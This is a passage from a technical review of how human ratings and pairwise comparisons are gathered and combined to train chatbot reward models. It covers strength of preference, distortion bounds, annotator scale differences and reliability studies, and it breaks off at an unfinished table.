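where $F(k)$ is the predicted share of ratings at or below level *k*, and the bracketed term is 1 if *y* is at or below *k* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If two annotators rate an answer 1 and two rate it 5, predicting a 3 with certainty scores 2 on average. Predicting an even split between 1 and 5 scores 1, the best possible. The best prediction is always the true distribution, however unequal the steps between levels are.

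On 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average distance between predicted and actual distributions from 0.565 to 0.352, on a measure that runs from 0 to 0.83. The best method that only adjusted the model's output probabilities reached 0.377. Retraining the model itself reached 0.338 but trained 88 times as many parameters. The correction also raised the average rank correlation with people's mean ratings from 0.449 to 0.579, so predicting the spread didn't make it worse at predicting the average. But it needs human ratings for each quality it judges, and in early tests a correction learned on one benchmark transferred poorly to others.

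A small panel's answers can contain more information about the spread of opinion than a simple tally shows. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used answers from up to 20 of them to predict how the other 19 would answer. One method shifted the observed distribution towards a typical one. The other used a model trained to make the prediction, and matched the first method's accuracy with 54% fewer people. It needed 44% fewer when answers were on a 5-point scale, and had almost no advantage when they were yes-or-no.

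The tally does worse because it doesn't use how far each answer is from the level in question. When estimating how many people would answer above 0, it counts a +1 and a +5 equally, although a +5 may be stronger evidence that other people will be positive too. Yes-or-no answers don't contain this information, so the tally loses nothing there. The trained model needs earlier questions that many people have answered, which a project that collects three ratings per item won't have.

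After predicting the spread, a developer still needs a rule for choosing which answer the chatbot should give. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule on the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores, learned from comparisons alone. An answer that wins about 60% of the time against both weak and strong rivals gets a wide distribution. When they ranked answers by the 1st percentile of each distribution, their best version scored the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary pooled model, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. This rule lets a small group block an answer that most people like, which makes sense for dangerous requests but is harder to justify for matters of taste.

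## What an order leaves out: strength of preference and absolute level

However well developers combine annotators' rankings, the combined ranking doesn't show how much better one item is than another or whether any item is good enough.

Suppose annotators compare two pairs of chatbot answers. In the first pair, about a medicine, answer A gives the correct dose and answer B gives a dangerous one. In the second, about a film, answer C is slightly better written than answer D. The annotators prefer A and C, so the training data contain one win for each. The first preference matters far more, but the data omit this difference in *strength*.

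Suppose a user asks how to make a poison. One answer gives full instructions and the other leaves out a step. Annotators prefer the incomplete answer because it is less dangerous, but the chatbot should give neither. In the data, this comparison looks the same as one between a good answer and an excellent one, so the *absolute level* is lost. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model can't restore the level, because the model estimates only differences between scores.

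### Trading one prompt against another

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that leaving out how strongly people prefer one option to another can lead developers to the wrong model.

1. *Developers care about whole models.* One model may answer medical questions better and another may answer film questions better, and the developer prefers one of the two overall.
2. *Training gives up quality on some prompts to gain it on others.* Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They tracked 100 held-out examples. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.
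3. *Comparisons within prompts don't fix the exchange rate.* They show which answer to each prompt is better, but not how many small improvements elsewhere would make up for one serious error.

No method that learns only from which answer is better on each prompt can find the best model for every preference a developer might have. Two models and two prompts are enough to prove this. Model 1 gives the better medical answer and model 2 gives the better film answer. One developer cares more about medicine and prefers model 1, while another cares more about films and prefers model 2. Both developers choose the same answer on each prompt, so any method receives the same data from both and returns the same model. That model is wrong for one of them, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help.

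Counting wins can favor a much worse model when preferences differ in strength. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model corrects a medical error, which is worth 100 units, and the other makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts but is worse by 99.6 units overall.

The theorem is correct, but it only rules out a guarantee. It doesn't show how often training on comparisons picks a worse model in practice. It also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Other orders carry more information, such as when people compare two whole models or say which of two improvements is larger. Whitfill and Slocum derive their own numerical values from an order of this kind, a developer's preferences between models, including models that choose among answers at random in fixed proportions. If these preferences meet some standard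 consistency conditions, they determine the value of every answer, apart from the choice of unit and a separate constant for each prompt.

Those constants don't affect which model is best, so choosing between models requires strengths of preference in a common unit, but not absolute levels. Graded comparisons, such as those Afsharrad and colleagues model, give some information about strength, provided "significantly better" means about the same amount on a medical prompt as on a film prompt.

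### What willingness to pay adds

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They then fit a reward function *r* by minimising

$$\left(r(y') - r(y) - w\right)^2$$

where *w* is the amount someone would pay to replace answer *y* with answer *y′*. The appeal of money is that a $5 improvement should be worth five $1 improvements, whatever the prompts. This holds if every extra dollar is worth the same to the person paying.

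Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such amounts for pairs of chatbot answers. They said that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than just choosing a winner, though nobody seems to have timed it. The amounts look sensible in the examples Whitfill and Slocum show. In a pair with a high amount, the worse answer was just a spreadsheet error message, while both answers in a low-amount pair correctly explained what a nuclear family is.

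The researchers trained one chatbot on the amounts and another on ordinary comparisons. On held-out pairs, the first predicted the amounts with a squared error 55.92% lower than the second. The researchers take this as a sign that the amounts contain real information about strength of preference, but the test favours the first chatbot, because only that one was trained on amounts, and its training minimised the same squared error that the test measures.

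Predicting values close to 0 could by itself produce much of the reduction in error. Suppose every true amount is 1 or −1, depending on which answer is better. A model that guesses 1 or −1 at random is off by 0 or 2, so its average squared error is 2. A model that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of 1, which is 50% lower, although it has learned nothing about which answer is better.

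Another experiment tested the theorem more directly. The researchers used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on comparisons. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. In these, the amounts led to an acceptable choice 91.7% of the time and the comparisons 33.3%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right if the labeller was indifferent.)

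This is the best evidence in the paper that strengths help. However, the same people gave the amounts and the overall verdicts, so some may have just added up the amounts they had named. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

Training chatbots on the real labels gave smaller differences:

| | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
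|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 33.3% | 33.7% |

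The pattern fits the theory, since the chatbot trained on amounts did better on substance and worse on style. But both chatbots ranked the preferred answer higher only about half the time, and the weighted figure again uses the kind of label that only one of them was trained on. The results also depended on a training setting that controls how closely a chatbot stays to its original version. With a looser setting, the first row became 50.0% and 65.0%, and with a tighter one both figures fell to 34.0%. These changes are larger than most of the differences in the table.

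The advantage was much larger with simulated labels. Training on strengths gave a 50% higher average reward than training on comparisons, and did better after 2,000 steps than training on comparisons did after 14,000. The simulated labels were exact differences in the reward the researchers used for scoring, so the result shows how much perfect strength labels would help.

Dollar amounts, like ratings, are numbers on a personal scale. Nobody actually paid, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds stated and real payments broadly similar. An amount of zero means the two answers are equally good, so amounts avoid the problem of lenient and strict labellers. Some labellers still name larger amounts than others, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. As with ratings, this also removes real differences between people, and it can't correct uneven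 steps, such as a habit of jumping from $1 to $5 to $20. Each training pair had only one labeller. On a small separate set that several people labelled, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

### Reading strength from how often people choose

Reward models already learn something about strength of preference from comparisons, because a Bradley–Terry fit treats a preference that people often reverse as weak. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) notes that if one person judged every pair many times, the fit would recover that person's values for all the answers, apart from an added constant.

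This stops working when choices are nearly unanimous. The table shows what the model predicts for larger and larger differences in score.

| Difference in score | Chance of preferring the better answer | Chance that 100 judgements all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | Almost zero |
| 4 | 98.2% | 16% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 78% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

If 100 judgements all favour one answer, the difference between the two answers could easily be 6, 8 or 80. Whitfill and Slocum add that frequency may be the wrong measure even with unlimited data, because it shows how easily people can tell which answer is better, which isn't always how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so a Bradley–Terry fit would treat the two improvements as equally large.

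Strength of preference is even harder to infer from real datasets because they usually contain only one comparison per pair, which isn't enough to show how often people choose each answer. A reward model can estimate that frequency by pooling similar pairs, but different people will have judged them. If answers like A beat answers like B 73% of the time, everyone may slightly prefer A, or 73% of people may strongly prefer A while the rest strongly prefer B.

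The logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model describes how judgements of one pair vary, not how strengths are distributed across different pairs. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that their labellers' amounts don't follow this curve, but that doesn't support their conclusion that the model is wrong.

It may also be possible to estimate strength of preference without asking anyone for a number. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time people take to choose, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Because some people are faster than others, the method compares times only within one annotator or a similar group. If an annotator takes 1.2 seconds to choose A over C and 2.3 seconds to choose A over B, the method treats A's lead over C as larger than its lead over B. B is then probably better than C, although nobody compared them.

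The method ranks comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking. In simulations, it matched the performance of a Bradley–Terry fit with 61–83% as much data, and a control with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the timing. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings determine people's values up to a linear transformation. Rankings can therefore reveal strength of preference if they cover the differences between items as well as the items themselves, whether people rank those differences directly or response times are used to rank them. But response speed may have the same weakness as frequency, because a spelling mistake can be quicker to spot than a wrong dose.

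### How much value an order can lose

Researchers who study voting use *distortion* to measure how much value is lost when a choice is based only on the order of people's preferences, without their strength. Distortion is the highest average value any choice could give people, divided by the average value they get from the choice based on order. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and 2 means people get half the value they could have had. Theorists usually calculate it for the population that makes it highest.

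Gölz and colleagues apply this measure to chatbots. In their model, each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and compares one pair. A user who values two answers at $u_a$ and $u_b$ picks the first with probability σ(β(u_a − u_b)), where β measures how consistently people pick the answer they value more. They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

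when there are many possible answers.

An example shows where the loss comes from. Let β be 5, and suppose that a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining four fifths value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When A is compared with another answer, the first group picks A 99.3% of the time and the second group picks it 37.8% of the time. Overall, A wins

$$0.2 \times 0.993 + 0.8 \times 0.378 \approx 0.50$$

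of its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly against one another, since every user values them equally. Every pair is therefore almost exactly tied, and a slight change in the size of the groups would make the ties exact. No method could then tell which answer is A. Yet A is worth 0.2 on average and each of the others only 0.08, so picking an answer at random from a long list gives a distortion of about 2.5.

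A's value doesn't show in the comparisons because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The first group's preference is ten times as strong as the second group's, but its choice probability is only about four times as far from 50%.

| Consistency, β | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest worst-case distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
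| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The worst case gets worse when users are more consistent, because their comparisons show more reliably which answer they prefer but reveal less about how strongly they prefer it.

The choice of method also affects distortion. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. The usual method, which trains a chatbot on a reward model's scores, tends towards the Borda winner. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high. If the chatbot must also stay close to its original version, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The reward model fits the pairs that people compared most often, but the chatbot may have to choose between two answers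 that people rarely compared.

Measured losses have been much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned two of each person's ratings into a comparison that always favored the higher-rated coffee, so the theoretical worst case had no upper limit. They measured how well each method served six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in whichever group fared worst, so that group got about 78% of the value it could have had.

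A method that served different mixes to different groups reduced this figure to 1.08, while still learning from one comparison per person. Much of the loss therefore came from giving everyone the same mix rather than from missing information about how strong people's preferences were. The experiment also kept every mix fairly close to equal shares of the four coffees, which limited the possible loss. An exactly equal mix had a distortion of 1.12.

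Someone who accepts the case for using rankings might still object to distortion as a measure, because calculating it requires adding one person's values to another's. Brodkey and colleagues used rescaled ratings as the true values. If people's numbers aren't comparable, neither the best average nor the loss has a definite size.

### What scores from unknown scales still reveal

Even when annotators' scales differ in unknown ways, each person's ratings can contain more information than their order. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, contrary to what many researchers believe.

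Suppose two reviewers are randomly assigned one item each and score it from 0 to 1. Each reviewer gives higher scores to better items but can otherwise use the scale in any way. Neither reviewer has rated both items, so a method that relies on order can do no better than a coin flip. Choosing the higher-scored item isn't reliably better. If one reviewer always scores above 0.6 and the other always below 0.4, the lenient reviewer's item always gets the higher score, but it is the better item only half the time.

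Wang and Shah's solution is to choose the higher-scored item with a probability that increases with the gap between the scores. The simplest version uses the probability

$$\frac{1 + |x - y|}{2}$$

where *x* and *y* are the two scores. To see why it works, let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the scores that reviewer 1 would give the better and the worse item, and let $a_2$ and $b_2$ be the scores that reviewer 2 would give them.

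| Who rates the better item | Score of better item | Score of worse item | Probability of choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | $a_1$ | $b_2$ | $(1 + a_1 - b_2)/2$ |
| Reviewer 2 | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $(1 + a_2 - b_1)/2$ |

The formulas in the last column also hold when the better item gets the lower score, since the difference is then negative and the probability falls below one half. Both assignments are equally likely, so the overall probability is the average of the two:

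$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(a_1 - b_1) + (a_2 - b_2)}{4}$$

Each reviewer would score the better item higher, so both differences are positive, and the result is always above one half.

Suppose a lenient reviewer would score the items 0.9 and 0.7, and a strict one would score them 0.4 and 0.2. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and the rule chooses correctly 85% of the time. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.7 and 0.4, and the rule chooses correctly 35% of the time. The average is 60%. The lenient reviewer's item scores higher in both cases, but the gap is wider when that item is the better one.

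The rule's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 50%. If each reviewer would score the two items only 0.02 apart, for example, it is right 51% of the time. When reviewers use the scale in the same way, the rule does worse than choosing the higher score, which would then always be right. In one simulation, a similar rule made about 25% fewer errors than coin flipping when both reviewers reported the true values. When one reviewer added a full point to every score, it made about 9% fewer errors, while choosing the higher score did no better than coin flipping.

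The result gives little support to averaging. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to beat a coin flip in the two-reviewer case. When separate groups of reviewers rate the two items, comparing the groups' means or medians isn't guaranteed to beat it either, however large the groups are. Applying the randomised rule to pairs of scores and taking a majority vote is.

Wang and Shah also use the rule to improve rankings of many items. They start with an order that fits all the comparisons, then apply the rule to neighbouring items whose order the comparisons don't determine. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, this method recovers the full order more often than any method that uses only comparisons. In simulations that measured how far the estimated order was from the true one, the improvement shrank as the list grew.

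### When extra detail is mostly noise

Yannakakis and colleagues argue that annotators add noise rather than valid information when they try to give absolute values, so asking only for an order can yield more information. This is their reply to the general objection that an order contains less information than a set of numbers.

Wang and Shah's theorem is compatible with this, because it shows that scores contain some information beyond order, but that information may be worth very little. Wang and Shah prove that the two-reviewer guarantee still holds when scores are noisy, though noise could shrink an already small gain. They also limit their argument to careful work such as peer review. They note that in quick crowdsourced tasks, people's scores may not match their own rankings, and rankings are often easier and faster to give. Much of the labelling for machine learning is more like those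 quick tasks.

Yannakakis and colleagues also argue that rankings can preserve intensity, because a model trained on well-chosen comparisons outputs a number for each item. This is less convincing, because such a model always outputs numbers, and the distances between them depend partly on the loss function, as with the equal spacing that the squared-margin loss produces.

Supporters of rankings can better address the loss of absolute level by deliberately choosing reference answers for comparison. They argue that an explicit baseline is better than one that shifts unnoticed. For the poison request, annotators could compare each answer with a polite refusal. Both sets of instructions would lose to the refusal, which shows that neither is acceptable. Using several reference answers of increasing quality would create a rating scale whose levels are concrete examples.

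### Ratings as comparisons with a threshold

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, build a model on a similar idea. Their model, SCoRa, treats a rating as a comparison between an item and an imaginary reference item. In the simplest version, with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and suitable units, comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and

$$ P(a \text{ gets a thumbs up}) = \sigma(s_a - s_0)$$

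where $s_0$ is the score of the reference item. The model learns this threshold from the data along with the items' scores, so both kinds of judgement help to place items on one scale. Finer ratings also fit the model, with values above zero counting in an item's favour and values below zero against it.

The threshold supplies the absolute level that comparisons lack. With the threshold at 0, we can compare a pair of bad answers with a pair of good ones.

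| | Scores | Chance of preferring the second answer | Chance of a thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad answers | −3 and −1 | 88% | 5% and 27% |
| Two good answers | 1 and 3 | 88% | 73% and 95% |

We can easily tell the two pairs apart using ratings, but not using comparisons. However, SCoRa uses the same threshold for every rating, so it doesn't account for lenient and strict annotators, or for one person whose standards drift.

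Fageot and colleagues used simulated judgements of 100 items to test how best to divide a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons. When a rating and a comparison used the same amount of the budget and all items mattered equally, mixing them brought no benefit. With enough data, ratings alone, comparisons alone and a mix of the two all recovered the scores almost perfectly, though comparisons alone did slightly better than the others.

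Mixing ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone under different conditions. A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating, and a few items were far better than the rest. The accuracy measure gave much more weight to the best items, so an item scoring 5 points higher counted about 148 times as much. The simulation collected the ratings first and used them to choose which items to compare, favouring pairs in which both seemed good. With the largest budget, the weighted correlation with the true scores was over 0.9 for a mix, compared with about 0.6 for either kind of judgement alone. Any split that gave at least 10% of the budget to each kind did about equally well.

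The gain makes sense because thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness as near-unanimous choices. An excellent item and an outstanding one both get a thumbs up almost every time, so ratings barely separate them. Comparing the two directly is more informative because their scores are closer to each other than to the threshold for a thumbs up. Ratings take little effort to collect, though, and they can show which items are worth comparing.

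The simulation probably overstates the benefit. In the condition with only comparisons, it chose pairs at random because it had no earlier results to guide the choice. Part of the gain may therefore come from choosing pairs well instead of from mixing two kinds of judgement. The largest budget would also allow 1,000 independent ratings of every item, but Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that collecting even several independent ratings of the same item from one user seems unrealistic.

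A developer who uses ratings only to fix the absolute level may need far fewer of them than one who also uses them to order the answers. The title *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* sums up this division of labour. If comparisons link all the answers to a prompt, rating one of them often enough to locate it relative to the threshold also locates the others. But if annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt needs its own ratings, unless the model can infer the level from similar prompts.

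## Reliability and accuracy: ratings and comparisons tested side by side

A developer choosing between ratings and comparisons needs to know how far to trust people's answers in each format. *Reliability* is the tendency to get the same answer again, from the same person or someone else, while *validity* is the tendency to get the right answer. If annotators all mistake length for helpfulness, their labels can be reliable but often wrong.

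People can also be consistent in their own ratings but disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay. In 24 repeat ratings of overall similarity, annotators gave the same rating 16 times and never moved by more than one point. Yet the rank correlation between different annotators was only 0.467. We would expect this if each person has a steady view of similarity, or a steady way of using the scale, that others don't share.

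### Why higher agreement can mislead

A coarser question can raise agreement without making annotators more accurate. Suppose one annotator rates four answers 5, 4, 2 and 1, and another rates them 4, 5, 1 and 2. Their ratings never match. If they are asked only whether each answer is above 3, they agree on all four, and their agreement is perfect even after correcting for chance. But the new labels don't show which of the two good answers is better, and the annotators still disagree about that.

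Fewer options also produce more agreement by chance. Five people guessing at random will all give the same answer 1.2% of the time with three options and 0.16% of the time with five.

The five experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* judged paintings in both formats. They all gave the same answer for 42.4% of comparisons but only 5.7% of ratings. A comparison had three possible answers (a win for either painting or a tie), and a rating had five. When the researchers converted each expert's ratings into wins and ties for the same pairs, unanimity rose to 28.7%, so most of the gap came from what counted as agreement in each format.

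Discarding disputed items has a similar effect. In the HelpSteer2 preference data, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences, 0.843 after they discarded outlying judgements and disputed pairs, and 0.878 after they dropped pairs with no clear winner. The remaining labels may well be better, but the rise in kappa doesn't show that they are, because removing disagreements raises agreement whether or not the majority is right.

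Measured agreement also depends on the statistic. In the emoji benchmark, Sadab and Sakhawat found a correlation of 0.166 between two annotators whose ordinal Krippendorff's alpha was −0.109, slightly worse than chance. Alpha counts a difference in leniency between annotators as disagreement, while correlation does not. Correlation therefore matters more to someone who needs only an order, and alpha to someone who needs the values.

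Measures of accuracy can favour one format in the same way. Suppose three items have true values of 1, 2 and 9. One model predicts 2.1, 1.9 and 9, and another predicts 1, 2 and 3.

| | Average squared error | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Second model | 12 | 1 |

Regression models are trained to minimize squared error, while models trained on pairs learn to put items in the right order. Martínez and colleagues used tau, which measures agreement in order, so their experiments give models trained on pairs an advantage. That is fair if developers will use only the order, but it doesn't show that these models are better in general.

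### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can test validity by asking questions that have a right answer. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task had 100 workers, each randomly assigned either to answer with numbers or to compare items in pairs.

Five of the seven tasks had known answers. In these, workers judged how much of a box a circle filled, the ages of people in photographs, the distances between American cities, the number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph and the pitch of piano notes. In the other two, which had no known answers, they judged the quality of advertising taglines and the relevance of images to a search for "Internet".

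The researchers turned the numbers into an order by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, with a tie counting as half an error. For taglines and images, "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other. The 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues gives these results:

| | Error, comparisons | Error, scores turned into order | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
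| Circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Image relevance | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons produced fewer errors than ratings in all five tasks with a known answer. The gap was large for circles and piano notes, which people can see or hear but rarely have to put a number on. With about 50 workers in each group, the gaps of two to four points in the other tasks could be due to chance.

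The experiments suggest that, at least for some tasks, people don't compare two items by scoring each and subtracting, and that a direct comparison can avoid errors that scoring introduces. An order derived from ratings keeps those errors, which is a reason to ask for comparisons directly when there is a choice. These results counter a common argument that comparisons can never be better than scores, because anyone with two scores can work out their order and processing data can't add information. That argument assumes people compare items by scoring them first.

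The times in the table are for whole tasks, not single judgements. If each item appeared in only one pair, the comparison version required half as many answers as the scoring version, and each comparison took 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as a score. The table is therefore weak evidence that comparing is faster.

### When comparing wins on an equal budget

A comparison may contain fewer errors than a score but also says less, so Shah and colleagues worked out which format gives better estimates from the same number of judgements. Suppose *n* judgements cover *d* items evenly. Let $\sigma_c$ be the standard deviation of the noise in a score, and σ that of the noise in the difference someone perceives between two items. The average squared error per item is

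$$\text{scores: } \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n} \qquad \text{comparisons: between } b_\ell\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} \text{ and } b_u\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

where the figure for comparisons is for the hardest set of items. The constants $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend on the noise and on how widely the items vary in quality. Comparing is sure to win if $b_u\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and scoring is sure to win if $b_\ell\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$.

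The factor *d*/*n* cancels, so the same format is better whether each item gets ten judgements or a hundred, as long as there are enough for the formulas to hold. A developer can therefore measure the noise in both formats in a small pilot with known answers and use the result to choose the format for the full project.

The proven bounds are too loose to show which method is more accurate in most real cases. In the 2014 version, $b_u$ is at least 80, so comparisons are guaranteed to be more accurate only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. For items of nearly equal quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives an error of about 0.79σ²*d*/*n* for comparisons. Comparisons are then more accurate if σ² is less than about 1.27 times $\sigma_c^2$. If people compared items by scoring both and subtracting, σ² would be twice $\sigma_c^2$, and comparisons would need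 57% more judgements to be as accurate as scores.

The researchers also combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers from each group, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results:

| | Spelling mistakes | City distances | Piano notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, comparisons | 0.358 | 0.168 | 0.444 |
| Squared error, scores | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.508 |
| Tau, comparisons | 0.277 | 0.547 | 0.513 |
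| Tau, scores | 0.129 | 0.085 | 0.304 |

For spelling, which method does better depends on the measure. Comparisons have a higher tau, and scores have a slightly lower squared error, though the difference in squared error is well within the margin of error.

The figures for city distances need caution. A tau of 0.085 means that the combined scores put the distances in almost random order. Yet a single worker's scores reportedly ordered consecutive distances correctly 80% of the time, which would normally suggest a tau of about 0.6. The 2014 version reported the same tau but an error rate of 46%, which fits that tau much better than the later paper's 20%. Piano notes are the safer example of comparisons doing better than ratings on both measures.

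### Emotion and art

Judgements of emotion have no correct answers to check against, so experiments mostly test reliability. In *Rating vs. Preference* (2011), Yannakakis and Hallam had players of two very different games report their feelings through both ratings and comparisons. The results were broadly consistent, but the order of reporting significantly affected the ratings. This is stronger evidence that raters' standards drift than that ratings and comparisons measure different things.

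Yannakakis and Martínez introduced AffectRank in *Grounding Truth via Ordinal Annotation* (2015). Annotators use it to report changes in emotion as they watch a video, instead of rating the emotion's level on a scale. In a small experiment, annotators agreed with each other significantly more when using AffectRank than when using FeelTrace, a rating tool. Part of that gain may come from the coarser question, since people have fewer ways to disagree about whether an emotion rose than about its exact level.

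*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* allows a closer comparison because the same experts judged the same items in both formats. It covers 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts per category. The experts rated five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, from 1 to 5. After resting for two days, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on the same qualities.

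| | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five experts' rankings (Kendall's W, from 0 to 1) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Rank correlation between two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Rank correlation of each expert with the consensus | 0.777–0.923 | 0.714–0.870 |
| Tau between two experts | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Agreement on single pairs beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
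| Sets of a good, a medium and a poor painting in the right order | 92% | 86% |

Comparisons did better on every measure, but the first four rows give them an advantage. Each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons but received only one rating per quality, so random errors in the comparisons had more chance to cancel out. Fleiss' kappa removes this advantage by setting one comparison against the order of two ratings, and comparisons still scored higher in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

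The last row comes closest to a test of validity, since it uses quality levels that experts had agreed on in discussion. The gap there is six points. The experts had already seen every painting before comparing them, which may have helped the comparisons, but while rating they could consult reference paintings for each level, which most annotators can't do. Altogether, this is good evidence that comparisons have a moderate advantage.

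The researchers then used the ratings to put the comparisons on a 1-to-5 scale. For each quality, they chose up to six paintings that the experts had rated most consistently, at levels 2, 3 and 4, as anchors. They estimated latent scores with the Elo system from chess. After each comparison, painting *i* moves from its current score $q_i$ to

$$q_i + K(o - E)$$

where *o* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, *E* is the result the current scores predict, and *K* sets the size of the step. If two paintings have equal scores and *K* is 32, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. After each pass through all the comparisons, every anchor moves 15% of the way back towards the score that its ratings imply. An S-shaped curve then converts the latent scores to the 1-to-5 scale.

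A second method, a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, gave scores that differed from these by only 0.157 points on average. Without the anchors, the two methods differed by 0.282. The final scores therefore depend little on the algorithm, but they could still be wrong, because both methods used the same comparisons and anchors.

### A slider against an elaborate ranking

Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that best-worst choices gave more reliable scores for the positivity of words and phrases than the same total number of ratings. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, reached a less favourable conclusion when they tried to use the method on thousands of items.

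They ranked about 4,000 Amazon reviews by how positive they were, using a procedure based on the quicksort sorting algorithm. A worker sees four reviews and picks the most positive and the most negative. Each later set shows these two as reference points alongside two new reviews, and the worker's choices place each new review above, between or below them. The procedure repeats within each of the three resulting groups, so three rounds produce 27 ordered groups.

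The researchers also had ten workers judge each of 100 reviews on six simpler scales. The average position on a single slider from negative to positive had a rank correlation of 0.881 with the stars the reviewers had given, and an ordinary seven-level scale did equally well. Single slider judgements were also quick to collect and matched the elaborate ranking well. Han and colleagues conclude that researchers can comfortably use a slider.

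That conclusion is sensible for product reviews, where people usually make their feelings clear, but it may not apply to subtler qualities. The stars are also ratings, from reviewers with their own response functions, and the experiment didn't test which method matches the stars better at the same cost.

In the same paper, models trained on 500 slider judgements did better with pairs of ratings from different people, which Martínez and colleagues advise never using. The models' rank correlation with the elaborate ranking was 0.66 with these pairs and 0.59 with pairs from the same worker. This was probably because requiring both ratings to come from the same worker left fewer pairs, and with 4,000 judgements the difference almost disappeared.

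The second problem appeared with chatbot replies, on which workers' scores had a correlation of only 0.3. Models trained on individual scores reached a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.32 with people's judgements, while models trained on pairs reached 0.27 to 0.32. Training on pairs brought no clear gain, even though rank correlation should favour it.

### The same answers, rated and compared

Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers often seem to contradict each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for the same answers, then checked 500 pairs to see whether the order of the ratings matched the direct comparison.

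| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
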